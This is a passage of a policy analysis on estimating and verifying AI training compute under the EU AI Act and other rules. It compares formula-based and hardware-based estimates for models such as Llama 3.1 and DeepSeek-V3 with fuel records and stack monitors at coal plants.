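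None of this is ready for large-scale use. A software version could come first. It would use security features already in some processors to sign a record of the programs they run, but it would probably not withstand a skilled attacker with physical access. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that reveals tampering could be ready within one to three years. They also think the monitoring processor could go into the network cards that connect chips, which are easier to replace than the chips.

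Building the device into the AI chip would be more secure but would take longer to deploy. Changing the leading designs would take an estimated one to four years, and it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stopped being useful for the most advanced models. If manufacturers had started when the proposal appeared in April 2025, the new chips would have replaced the older ones for those models between late 2028 and early 2033. A year after the proposal, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the project as at an early design stage.

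## Whether the two compute methods play the roles of fuel records and stack monitors

Comparing American coal plants' fuel records with their stack readings was informative because the two came from different instruments. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have each published enough about one model to calculate its training compute both ways. The two results for each model agree fairly well when the calculation uses the developer's own utilisation figure, but they share so many inputs that the agreement is weak evidence.

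### Llama 3.1 405B

The formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the detailed count, which includes attention, gives 4.06 × 10^25. For the hardware-based estimate, Meta's model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 38 to 43% of the 16-bit peak speed. At 38%, the result is

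30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.38 = 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP

and at 43% it is 4.7 × 10^25. These figures are 3% and 16% above the detailed count.

Stoppages probably explain much of the gap. MFU measures how fast the chips work while training is running, but the chips also sit idle while a job restarts after a fault. Training stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, and Meta reported that effective training time was just over 90% of the total. With 16,384 chips and passages of ordinary length, each chip averaged 400 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP would take 28.2 million chip-hours, or 91% of the hours listed on the model card.

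An analyst who knew the hours but not the utilisation would get a less accurate result. Assuming 50% utilisation, as the European Commission does in its worked examples, would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama, 35% above the detailed count.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training run took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

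DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. An analyst might therefore use the 8-bit peak speed of 1,978 trillion FLOP/s and assume 50% utilisation. That gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost three times the formula's result. Adding the 124,000 hours that DeepSeek spent on later stages raises the estimate to 9.9 × 10^24, just below the AI Act's higher threshold.

The assumed utilisation was far too high. DeepSeek's later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), reports that each chip averaged 432 trillion FLOP/s, or 385 trillion if half of the attention work is left out. Both figures are about 20% of the 8-bit peak. The difference of 47 trillion is half of the attention work, so attention accounts for 94 trillion FLOP/s in total and everything else for 338 trillion.

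| Speed per chip | Result for 2.664 million hours |
|---|---|
| 50% of the 8-bit peak | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 50% of the 16-bit peak | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 432 trillion FLOP/s, all attention | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| 385 trillion FLOP/s, half of attention | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 338 trillion FLOP/s, no attention | 3.2 × 10^24 |

The last result is within 2% of the formula, which also leaves out attention.

The agreement between the two results is weaker confirmation than it seems. DeepSeek states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly 2,664,000. The company may have calculated the total hours from the training speed and the number of tokens instead of adding them up from a log, in which case the two results had to agree.

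### Agreement within a factor of two

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree, and differ by a factor of two at most, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. For 23 models in Epoch AI's database, they found an average difference of a factor of 1.4, give or take 0.68. If 0.68 is a standard deviation, a difference of slightly more than two would not be unusual, so the factor of two is not a firm limit.

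The two sets of figures were also strongly correlated, with an R² of 0.897. But if the 23 models differ greatly in size, even two rather inaccurate methods would produce a high correlation. The same problem weakened the comparison of logarithms in the dispute over Quick's coal plant study.

A twofold difference between the methods can determine whether a model counts as above a legal threshold. For example, one method could give 7 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.4 × 10^25, on opposite sides of the 10^25 threshold. The Commission accepts an error of only 30%. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the rules, but acknowledge that smaller differences are hard to attribute to fraud.

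Even a larger difference can have an innocent explanation. The chip-hours for the billion-parameter Model H, one of the Commission's examples, give 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at the assumed 50% utilisation. The formula would give the same total only if the developer had trained the model on 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest count the Commission gives for any other language model in its examples.

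The Commission does not name Model H, but *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists a Meta model of the same size, Llama-3.2-1B, with 9 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If Model H is Llama-3.2-1B, the two estimates differ by a factor of 12. That would mean either that the chips ran at only about 4% of their peak speed or that they also did work the formula leaves out, such as running a larger teacher model.

### Why MFU leads back to the formula

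*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines MFU as

MFU = R × F/(N × H)

where R is the number of tokens that the whole cluster processes per second, F the number of operations per token, N the number of chips and H the peak speed of one chip. The developer calculates F from the model's architecture, not from readings on the chips.

Using MFU as the utilisation in the hardware formula, with L as the running time, gives

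C = N × L × H × R × F/(N × H) = L × R × F

The number of chips and the peak speed cancel out. Running time multiplied by tokens per second is the total number of tokens, so the result is tokens × operations per token, the same as the architecture-based estimate.

Calculating an MFU doesn't require access to the chips. Meta reported that LLaMA 65B processed about 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 A100 chips. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates an MFU of 49.46% from that speed and the model's architecture.

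The choice of formula also affects estimates based on chip speed and running time. The same paper cites an equation from Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, that counts eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The extra two presumably cover a second forward pass, done to save memory. A developer that uses this equation to calculate its chips' speed, then multiplies that speed by the running time, will get a total a third higher than the usual formula gives.

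Any mistake in the operations per token therefore affects both estimates equally. In the 288-chip job that Pedersen and colleagues examined, the training software overstated the operations about threefold and reported an MFU of 54%. If the developer had multiplied that 54% by the chip-hours and peak speed, the hardware-based estimate would have equaled the software's total, and both would have been about three times the corrected figure.

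Erben and colleagues define utilisation in terms of tokens per second and the model's architecture, and they list MFU among the records a developer should supply, so their proposed comparison of two figures would often compare the formula with itself. They also suggest using the harmonic mean of the two as the final figure. Averaging reduces error only if the errors are at least partly independent, and the harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure than the ordinary average is. If one method gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the other 7.5 × 10^24, the harmonic mean is exactly 10^25, while the ordinary average is 1.125 × 10^25.

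The comparison can still reveal a wrong token count if the chip-hours come from a separate record. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens but reports 10 trillion. Its cloud bill covers the hours for all 15 trillion, so with a true MFU of 40% the hardware-based estimate would be 50% above the architecture-based one. But the developer could make the two estimates match by reporting an MFU of 27%, within the usual range of 20 to 60%. To catch this, a regulator would need evidence of the utilisation that does not come from the developer's own calculation.

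### Making the two figures independent

The clearest solution is to take utilisation from counters on the chips. The number of chips and their hours can come from a cloud bill or the scheduler's log. The peak speed depends on the number format, which an auditor can check in the training program. None of these figures depends on the parameter and token counts that the developer reports.

Pedersen and colleagues' comparison of 608 jobs is therefore a better counterpart to Quick's study of coal plants than Erben and colleagues' work on 23 models. Because it used counter readings, it revealed mistakes in the software that a comparison based on MFU could not have found. But it covered utilisation over individual jobs, not the total compute of a finished model.

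The token count also needs its own evidence. The program that feeds text to the model can log how many tokens it delivers. An auditor could compare that log with the number of training steps recorded in saved copies of the model, because each step normally processes a fixed number of tokens. A developer that controlled every record could still falsify them all consistently. A coal plant would find this harder, because its supplier keeps a separate record.

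The counters and the formula would still share some errors. If the developer omitted a cluster from its report, along with the training stage that ran on it, both figures would be too low by the same amount. The same thing happens when a plant leaves a boiler out of both its fuel records and its stack data.

### Electricity as a third figure

A third figure could help when the first two disagree, and every cluster already uses something that an electricity meter can record.

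Developers sometimes calculate the energy figures they publish instead of measuring them. Meta's model card lists 700 watts per chip, the H100's rated maximum. Multiplying this by 30.84 million chip-hours gives 21.6 gigawatt-hours. A regulator who divided that energy by 700 watts would only recover the chip-hours Meta started with.

Meta's carbon figures appear to come from the same calculation. The card attributes 8,930 tons of greenhouse gases to Llama 3.1 405B, 2,040 to the 70-billion-parameter version and 420 to the smallest. Dividing each figure by the electricity use calculated in this way gives 0.41 to 0.42 tons per megawatt-hour. In power-plant terms, Meta multiplied activity data by factors and measured neither the electricity nor the emissions.

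A real electricity meter would provide new information that doesn't depend on the developer's token or parameter counts. If each server of eight H100s drew 7.9 kilowatts, as in the test described earlier, the servers would use about 30 gigawatt-hours over Llama's reported chip-hours. A meter reading close to that would support the reported hours.

A record of power use over time could also show when training stopped. Meta, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says that tens of thousands of chips may raise or lower their power use at once, for example while they all wait for a copy of the model to be saved. This can change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts. An auditor could use the drops to estimate how much of the time the chips were not training, and so check a claim like Meta's 90%.

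An analyst still needs a utilisation figure to convert electricity into operations. If that figure is the developer's MFU, the estimate again depends on the model formula, because MFU is calculated with it.

A short test could provide the conversion instead. Nvidia publishes a standard test for its customers, *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025), in which 576 H100s train a copy of the Llama model on artificial data. With 16-bit numbers, each step takes 17.5 seconds and about 5.5 × 10^18 FLOP. If each group of eight chips draws 7.9 kilowatts, a step uses 2.8 kilowatt-hours. A full run with the same settings that used 2.8 gigawatt-hours would have taken about a million steps, or 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

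This conversion holds only while the settings stay the same. With 8-bit numbers, a step in Nvidia's test takes 11 seconds but involves the same number of operations. If the power were unchanged, the same 2.8 gigawatt-hours would power 59% more steps, and the estimate would rise to 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who did not know the number format could therefore be wrong by more than the Commission's margin.

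Electricity use can provide a third estimate of compute if somebody has measured the energy per step and counted the operations without using the developer's formula. Otherwise, it checks only the chip-hours. The equation that identifies the least accurate of three methods also needs typical differences across many cases. For a single model, an estimate that is far from the other two may still be the right one if the other two share an error.

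### Which method corresponds to which

The obvious comparison pairs the model formula with the fuel calculation and the hardware-based approach with stack monitoring. The first pairing fits well because both calculations multiply a recorded input (tokens or tonnes of coal) by a factor.

There is also a case for comparing the hardware-based approach to a stack monitor. A stack monitor measures carbon dioxide from any fuel, including fuel that the operator forgot to record. Erben and colleagues similarly value the hardware-based approach because it covers any training technique, as long as the work runs on chips the developer controls. For Model H, the hardware-based estimate may have included the work of a teacher model that the formula left out.

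But the hardware formula itself looks more like a fuel calculation. The chip-hours are activity data, a quantity that the developer takes from a log or a bill. The peak speed times the utilisation is a factor that converts each chip-hour into operations. For an H100 at 40% of its 16-bit peak, the factor is

989 × 10^12 × 3,600 × 0.4 = 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour

An assumed utilisation of 50% works like a default emission factor from a table, but is much less reliable. Quick put the error in his emission factors for coal at ±1.3%, whereas utilisation ranges from 20 to 60%, so the highest value is three times the lowest. Utilisation that a developer calculates from a sample of training steps is more like a laboratory analysis of coal samples.

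A method is a measurement if instruments read its inputs during operation, and a calculation if somebody takes them from a table, an assumption or another calculation. Either kind can involve multiplying several numbers, since even a stack monitor's computer multiplies the concentration by the gas flow. By this test, the European Commission's hardware-based approach can be either one, depending on where the utilisation figure comes from.

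| Emissions | Closest counterpart for training compute |
|---|---|
| Fuel records × emission factor | Tokens × operations per token |
| Supplier's invoice × default factor | Cloud bill × peak speed × assumed utilisation |
| Predictive monitoring from process sensors | Power readings converted with a fitted formula |
| Stack monitor | Counters on the chips |

Predictive monitoring closely resembles estimating compute from power readings. Both rely on a formula fitted to test results, and that formula can become inaccurate when conditions change.

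Counters are the closest equivalent to a stack monitor, but converting their readings to operations requires knowing the number format. Similarly, a plant that measures oxygen instead of carbon dioxide needs a table value for its fuel to calculate its carbon dioxide emissions.

The second reading is therefore more accurate for most published estimates. The hardware-based figures for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 are calculated from activity data, and calling them measurements would wrongly suggest that they are independent.

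### Carbon is conserved and operations are not

Burning fuel does not destroy carbon, so the fuel calculation and the stack monitor estimate the same quantity once the operator has allowed for carbon left in the ash and carbon from other sources such as limestone. If the two estimates still differ, at least one is wrong.

No such law connects the tokens that enter a training run with the operations the chips perform. For example, recomputation to save memory can raise a counter's total a third above the formula's estimate even when neither is wrong, and the finished model is the same.

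Part of this problem depends on how the developer trains the model. Meta writes that it was able to train Llama 3 on 8,000-token passages without this kind of recomputation. For that part of the run, a counter should have given a total close to the formula's result plus the operations used for attention. The same counter on another developer's cluster might need a large correction.

There is no single agreed way to count even the arithmetic that every model needs. DeepSeek reports both 432 and 385 trillion FLOP/s for the same chips over the same period. The figures differ by 12% only because the first counts attention in full and the second counts half of it. Nvidia counts it in full for its test. If Llama had trained only on passages of the length used in that test, Nvidia's method would give 4.13 × 10^25 FLOP for the whole run, and counting half of attention would give about 3.98 × 10^25.

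Carbon accounting also has some rules of this kind. A plant that burns qualifying wood has to correct its stack reading, much as a developer has to subtract recomputation and safety tests from a counter reading. But most coal plants need only small corrections, whereas the exclusions for a training run can determine whether a model passes the threshold.

In one respect, compute is easier to calculate than emissions. Coal varies from load to load, so the fuel calculation always involves sampling error. A developer that knows the training program and the size of its inputs can in principle count the operations in a training step exactly, whatever the temperature or age of the chips. Ordinary training on a fixed data set has no equivalent of the nitric acid plant's worn catalyst, which doubles emissions without changing the production records.

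Reinforcement learning comes closer to that case, because the length of the answers depends on the model. The AI company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it trained a model with 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks, during which the model attempted tasks more than 100 million times.

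These numbers do not determine the total compute. If the chips averaged 132 trillion FLOP/s over the four weeks, the reinforcement learning took as much compute as the first stage. If they averaged 262 trillion FLOP/s, which is only about a quarter of the older H100's 16-bit peak, the two stages together reached 10^25 FLOP.

Calculating from the attempts instead makes such a high total look less likely. At eight operations per parameter per token, 100 million attempts would have to average about 360,000 tokens each to reach 10^25 operations. That is very long, but possible, because Reflection's model can handle up to a million tokens at a time. A log of the tokens generated or a counter reading would show whether the total was that high. The plan for the run would not, because nobody knew in advance how long the attempts would be.

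### Forecasting a run that has not started

Developers often decide how much compute to use before they decide on a model's size. Meta trained small models with budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and used the results to estimate the best model size for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate was 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta then trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

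A power station's operator can also forecast emissions, but those emissions depend on the weather, electricity demand and the price of gas. The number of allowances the operator owes is based on the past year's total, so a forecast doesn't affect it. Under the AI Act, a forecast of training compute can trigger the duty to notify the Commission, and a meter cannot provide that figure before training starts.

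The forecast becomes more reliable as the run approaches. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer 3 to 12 months away from training has only a rough idea of the model's size. By the time it commits the chips, a few days to two weeks before the start, it has fixed the model's design and can estimate the total with high confidence.

Either method can produce this forecast, but the hardware-based one requires guessing utilisation and stoppages. If Meta had expected 43% utilisation and no interruptions, it would have forecast 26.5 million chip-hours for the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and the actual figure was 16% higher. The architecture-based forecast would not have changed, because slower chips take longer to process the same tokens but do not need more operations.

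### Testing a meter on a known workload

A chip is much easier to test than a stack's flow monitor, because an auditor can run a program with a known number of operations on it.

Nvidia's test could serve this purpose. It runs for 50 steps, each processing 252 passages of 8,192 tokens. Nvidia puts the work at 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per passage, so the whole test takes 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. It lasts about a quarter of an hour on 576 chips. If the counters showed 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP, they would be reading about 10% high for this type of work.

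Nvidia's reference value counts attention in full, so a program that skips the unnecessary half would perform about 4% fewer operations. An auditor would have to know which program was running before attributing a difference of that size to counter error.

The test calibrates the counter, but the utilisation measured in it does not apply to other runs. Nvidia's chips achieved about 55% of their 16-bit peak. Meta's much larger cluster ran less efficiently and had to restart many times, so applying Nvidia's figure to Meta's chip-hours would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50% above the detailed count.

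An auditor could also repeat part of the actual training run. Developers save copies of a model during training so they can resume after a fault. Starting from one of these copies and using the original data, the auditor could run a few dozen steps, read the counters and compare the count with the formula's result. A training step is easy to repeat, unlike a year's emissions at a power plant, but a successful test covers only the steps the auditor chose and the settings in use at the time.

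## When a regulator should ask for a calculation, a meter reading or both

Under the AI Act, a developer can choose how to work out its model's training compute without prior approval from the AI Office. Emissions authorities, by contrast, approve each plant's monitoring plan. They require measurement where the inputs do not determine the emissions and accept calculation where fuel records are good. Whether compute needs similar rules depends mainly on how close a model is to a threshold and who controls the records.

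### What the law requires now

The European Commission's guidelines accept any method of estimating training compute if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must document the method, its assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission set a wide margin partly because providers often must estimate compute before training ends. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

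These rules appear to be unchanged. The Danish edition of the European Commission's own page, *Retningslinjer for omfanget af forpligtelser for udbydere af AI-modeller til almen brug* (2025), dates the guidelines 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown gives two dates in 2026, 28 April and 18 July, but describes no new method, so the 2026 dates are probably mistakes.

A future revision could make a large difference. The 2025 consultation draft set the lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it to 10^23 in the final version after deciding that its smaller example models came from non-commercial research groups and did not represent the models it wanted to cover.

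California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, use a higher threshold, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also don't prescribe how to calculate or measure the total. California counts integer as well as floating-point operations, and includes those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Just before these powers began, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those are not enough (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI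 models under AI Act*). The first test of the rules concerns incidents at AI companies (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*), so the 30% margin may not face a serious dispute for some time.

### What the 30% margin allows

The margin applies to the reported figure. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP and that figure is accurate to within the margin, the true amount is between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

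| Reported estimate | Range within the margin | Position relative to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | Below |
| 8 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25 | Above |

The uncertain zone runs from 10^25/1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^24, to 10^25/0.7, or about 1.43 × 10^25. Within it, the Commission relies on the provider's estimate. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 only has to keep tracking its compute, so a model that actually used 1.04 × 10^25 can avoid the extra duties even though its provider followed the guidelines.

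A provider can also influence the result by choosing the method. Suppose the architecture-based estimate for a model is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware-based estimate is 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, so each is within 30% of the other. The provider is not allowed to report a figure it believes to be wrong, but if it has no reason to trust one method more, it can report the lower figure, which is below the 10^25 threshold, and avoid notifying the Commission.

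A power station operator in the EU carbon market is less able to do this, because the authority approves its method in advance. The AI Office could similarly ask providers to name their method before the main training run and to explain any later change.

### Reasons to prefer hardware records

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware-based approach. Its formula is simple, and large developers already track their chips carefully because the chips are expensive. It also works for any training technique. If a developer invents a method that runs each example through the model five times, the chip-hours include the extra work without a new formula. Disclosing chip-hours also reveals less than disclosing the model's structure and the size of its data set.

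They also describe two weaknesses of chip records, which do not show how much compute each technique used and do not cover chips that the developer has no access to. Suppose a developer pays for 2 trillion tokens of private training data written by another company's model. The Commission counts the forward passes that produced them, at two operations per active parameter per token. The total is 2 × 10^23 FLOP if the other model has 50 billion active parameters, and 2 × 10^24 FLOP if it has 500 billion. The developer knows the number of tokens from the invoice but has to guess the size of the model.

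The first weakness matters more under the Commission's rules than under those Erben and colleagues recommended. They advised against excluding particular techniques from the count, but acknowledged that if the law does exclude some, only an architecture-based estimate is detailed enough. The Commission's final list excludes recomputation, the training of models that score answers, and the training of teacher models. Erben and colleagues' reasoning therefore favours an architecture-based estimate, with hardware records as a check.

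### Requiring both figures

To check what providers report, Erben and colleagues propose that each one submit both estimates. If the two differ by more than a factor of ten, or do not fit other information the provider has disclosed, the regulator would treat this as evidence of a breach. It could also ask for a detailed justification of each figure.

A tolerance of a factor of ten is far too wide to enforce a 30% margin. If a model's true figure is 10^25, the lowest report within the margin is 7.7 × 10^24 and the highest is 1.43 × 10^25. Two acceptable estimates can therefore differ by a factor of at most 1.3/0.7, or 1.86. If they differ by more, at least one is outside the margin.

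The tolerance works especially badly with the suggestion to use the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure. A provider could submit an architecture-based estimate of 5.5 × 10^24 and a hardware-based one of 5 × 10^25. These differ by a factor of 9.1, so they would pass the test. Their harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold, but if the hardware figure is right, training used five times the threshold amount.

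Erben and colleagues chose a wide tolerance because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. But that figure comes from outside researchers who had to guess some of the inputs, and a developer with its own logs should be more accurate. A regulator could start asking questions when the discrepancy reaches a factor of about two, and keep the factor of ten as a sign of a likely breach.

The calculation and the meter reading would first have to use the same definition, since recomputation alone can make a counter read a third too high. Small models could be exempt. If one method gives 10^24 FLOP and the other 3 × 10^24, even the higher figure is far below the threshold, despite the threefold gap.

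A regulator can more easily justify requiring a second figure for compute than for carbon dioxide, because an AI developer does not have to install anything as expensive as a stack monitor. But the developer must save the counter readings during the run, because they can't be recovered afterwards. A regulator that may want these readings should therefore request them before the run starts, for instance from any developer that expects to use more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

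Comparing two figures is a weaker check if the developer controls both. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison would not detect deliberate fraud, and a hardware-based estimate that takes its utilisation from MFU mostly repeats the formula-based calculation. Data from cloud companies would help, but a determined developer could split its training between several of them so that none sees the whole run.

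### Before training starts

The first notification has to be based on a calculation. For ordinary training on a fixed data set, the architecture-based estimate is better because it does not require guessing utilisation.

Suppose a developer books 4,000 H100s for 60 days. The chips could perform 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP at their 16-bit peak speed. At 20% to 60% utilisation, they would perform between 4.1 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator can't tell from the booking whether the model will pass the threshold. If the developer plans to train a model with 120 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

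The formula also shows when the plan would cross the threshold. This model reaches 10^25 FLOP after 13.9 trillion tokens. If the developer decides halfway through training to extend it to 14.5 trillion tokens, the total rises to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission from when it knows the total will cross the threshold, even if the extra training has not yet happened.

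Erben and colleagues recommend notifying in stages. The developer would send the first notification once it has allocated its chips, which they say happens a few days to four weeks before training. This notification would include the chips planned for each phase, their expected utilisation and number format, and the shortest and longest likely duration. The developer would send more detail after training and again once the model is final. A regulator could then replace the forecasts with readings as they become available.

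A developer that continuously updates an existing model, without a clear start or finish to training, has no single moment of this kind. Erben and colleagues suggest that it should notify the regulator when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

### Far above the threshold

For a model reported at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, one rough calculation is enough. The estimate would have to be 20 times too high for the model to fall below the 10^25 threshold, and the developer gains nothing by exaggerating. A counter reading that changed the figure to 1.7 × 10^26 would not change the developer's duties.

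Carbon rules work the other way round and set the strictest accuracy limits for the largest plants, because every tonne has a price.

The exact amount of training compute can still matter if a provider argues that its model should not count as a systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The European Commission considers how far the model is above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), along with evidence such as benchmark results. A provider with a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better argument than one with a model at 4 × 10^25. At 2 × 10^26, a 30% error would hardly affect the decision.

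### A reported figure of 8 × 10^24

Using both methods is worthwhile for a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider should first list the phases it included, since a forgotten stage of fine-tuning or data generation could easily add the 2 × 10^24 that would bring the total to 10^25. It should then compare the total with counter readings.

If the counters show 1.04 × 10^25 and the developer recomputed every layer, the corrected reading is three-quarters of that, 7.8 × 10^24. If the corrected reading and the developer's calculation are each uncertain by 10%, with independent errors, their average is 7.9 × 10^24, uncertain by about 7%, which puts the model safely below the threshold. If the corrected reading is 1.0 × 10^25 instead, the developer and the regulator need to find out what the extra compute was for.

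The AI Office may not know that such a model exists, because its provider does not have to notify the office. It can request the model's technical documentation, which must include the compute used for training. Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models whose benchmark performance is unusually high for their reported compute. This check might reveal a reported figure that is many times too low, but it could not distinguish 8 × 10^24 from 1.04 × 10^25, because better data or algorithms could easily explain such a small difference in performance.

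Emissions rules encourage better measurement by requiring an operator whose stack analyser fails to use a high substitute value, which costs it money until it repairs the instrument. A regulator could similarly apply the upper end of the uncertainty range to AI models. A provider that reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP with an uncertainty of 30% would then have to notify, because the upper end, 1.04 × 10^25, is above the Act's threshold of 10^25. If it could show that its figure was accurate to 10%, the upper end would be 8.8 × 10^24 and it would not have to notify. This would in effect lower the Act's threshold for providers with poor records, so the Commission might need a change in the law to do it.

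### Runs dominated by reinforcement learning

A plan for reinforcement learning may specify how many answers the model will write, but not how long they will be. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and its main training run took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer plans 200 million answers averaging 20,000 tokens each. At eight operations per parameter per token, that adds 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 7.2 × 10^24. If the model learns to reason at greater length and the average reaches 50,000 tokens, reinforcement learning takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the total rises to 1.2 × 10^25.

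A regulator should therefore require records made during the run. A log of every token generated would be enough if the developer also knew how many times the model processed each one. Counter readings are a safer main record because they include passes the developer forgot to list, such as those through a reference model.

The token log is still useful as a check and for separating answers the model generated for training from those it generated for tests.

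Erben and colleagues write that they had limited insight into how this kind of training works, because DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared details. Even so, their preference for hardware data is better founded here than for ordinary training, because reading a counter does not require knowing those details.

### A developer that owns its data centre

A developer that owns its data centre has no rental bill from another company to support its figure, and neither does a cloud company that trains its own models.

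Outsiders can still estimate how much computing the company's chips could have done. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters, using public statements and possibly sales data from chip makers. The number of chips, like a rental bill, sets an upper limit on the compute, and for a small cluster that limit may be enough to answer the question.

For a large company, the limit set by its chip count is so high that it is almost useless for estimating how much compute went into any one model. Meta announced in 2024 that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours, or 36 times that amount in a month.

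A regulator should ask such a developer for both an architecture-based estimate and counter readings, unless the model is clearly far above the threshold. The electricity company's meter can provide an outside check on the chip-hours, and an auditor can test the counters by running a known program. Erben and colleagues point out that the regulator, or a third party it trusts, needs access to the hardware to check compute directly. With documents alone, the regulator can only test whether the developer's account is consistent.

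Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a figure is false. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues recommend a secure channel for such reports. An engineer could reveal that the company left a whole training phase out of both estimates, an omission that neither method would reveal.

### A treaty between states that distrust each other

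The AI Office can demand more documents from a company and fine it for lying. A government that suspects another government of breaking a treaty has fewer options, and it cannot assume that the other side's companies, auditors or cloud providers are independent of their government. Neither a calculation nor a reading from software that the other side controls would be enough.

Such a treaty would need meters that inspectors could trust, for example sealed devices next to the chips that count their operations. Erben and colleagues describe a proposal in which chips record their own activity, regulators regularly inspect the records, and governments monitor the supply of chips so that none go missing. They think this could be very effective at detecting false figures and undeclared training runs. But the technology was not available when they wrote in 2025, and using it everywhere would require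 governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers to cooperate.

An accurate meter on a declared cluster would also miss training on a secret one, just as a stack monitor misses a boiler with its own chimney. A count accurate to 1% at known sites would be of little use if a hidden site could double the total. Governments would have to use satellite images, electricity data and intelligence to look for undeclared clusters.

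Until trusted meters exist, states could limit the number of chips at one site instead of counting operations. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP and assumes that no run lasts longer than 90 days. To reach that total in 90 days, a cluster needs a peak speed of at least 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. About 13,000 H100s can reach that speed with 16-bit numbers, or 6,500 with 8-bit numbers. Inspectors could count chips to check that no site exceeded 6,500, without learning anything about the models. The limit would fail if a state linked several sites, trained for longer than 90 days or used faster chips without telling the inspectors.

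A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used a similar measure. It required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach the EU's threshold in under three days. The government could learn from these reports which companies were able to train very large models, but not whether they had done so.

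### How much precision is worth having

One could object that this precision matters little. Between 2018 and 2024, the compute used for notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year, according to Erben and colleagues. At that rate, a 30% increase takes about two months, so a developer that avoids the threshold through a favourable estimate will probably exceed it with its next model. Erben and colleagues add that the threshold need not classify every model perfectly, because the Commission can also designate models below it.

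The objection is convincing for the companies with the largest models, which are already well above 10^25 FLOP and moving further from the threshold as compute grows. It is weaker for the companies behind them, which growth brings closer to the threshold. If a developer's largest model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and its compute grows four- to fivefold in a year, its next one will take between 1.2 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25, in or just above the uncertain zone.

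If 200 models between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, roughly 13% of them, or about 27, would fall between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP and need a closer look. Checking 27 models is more realistic for a small office than checking all 200. The number of models is very uncertain. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues for 2025 and 2026 ranged from 25 models above 10^25 FLOP to about 2,000.

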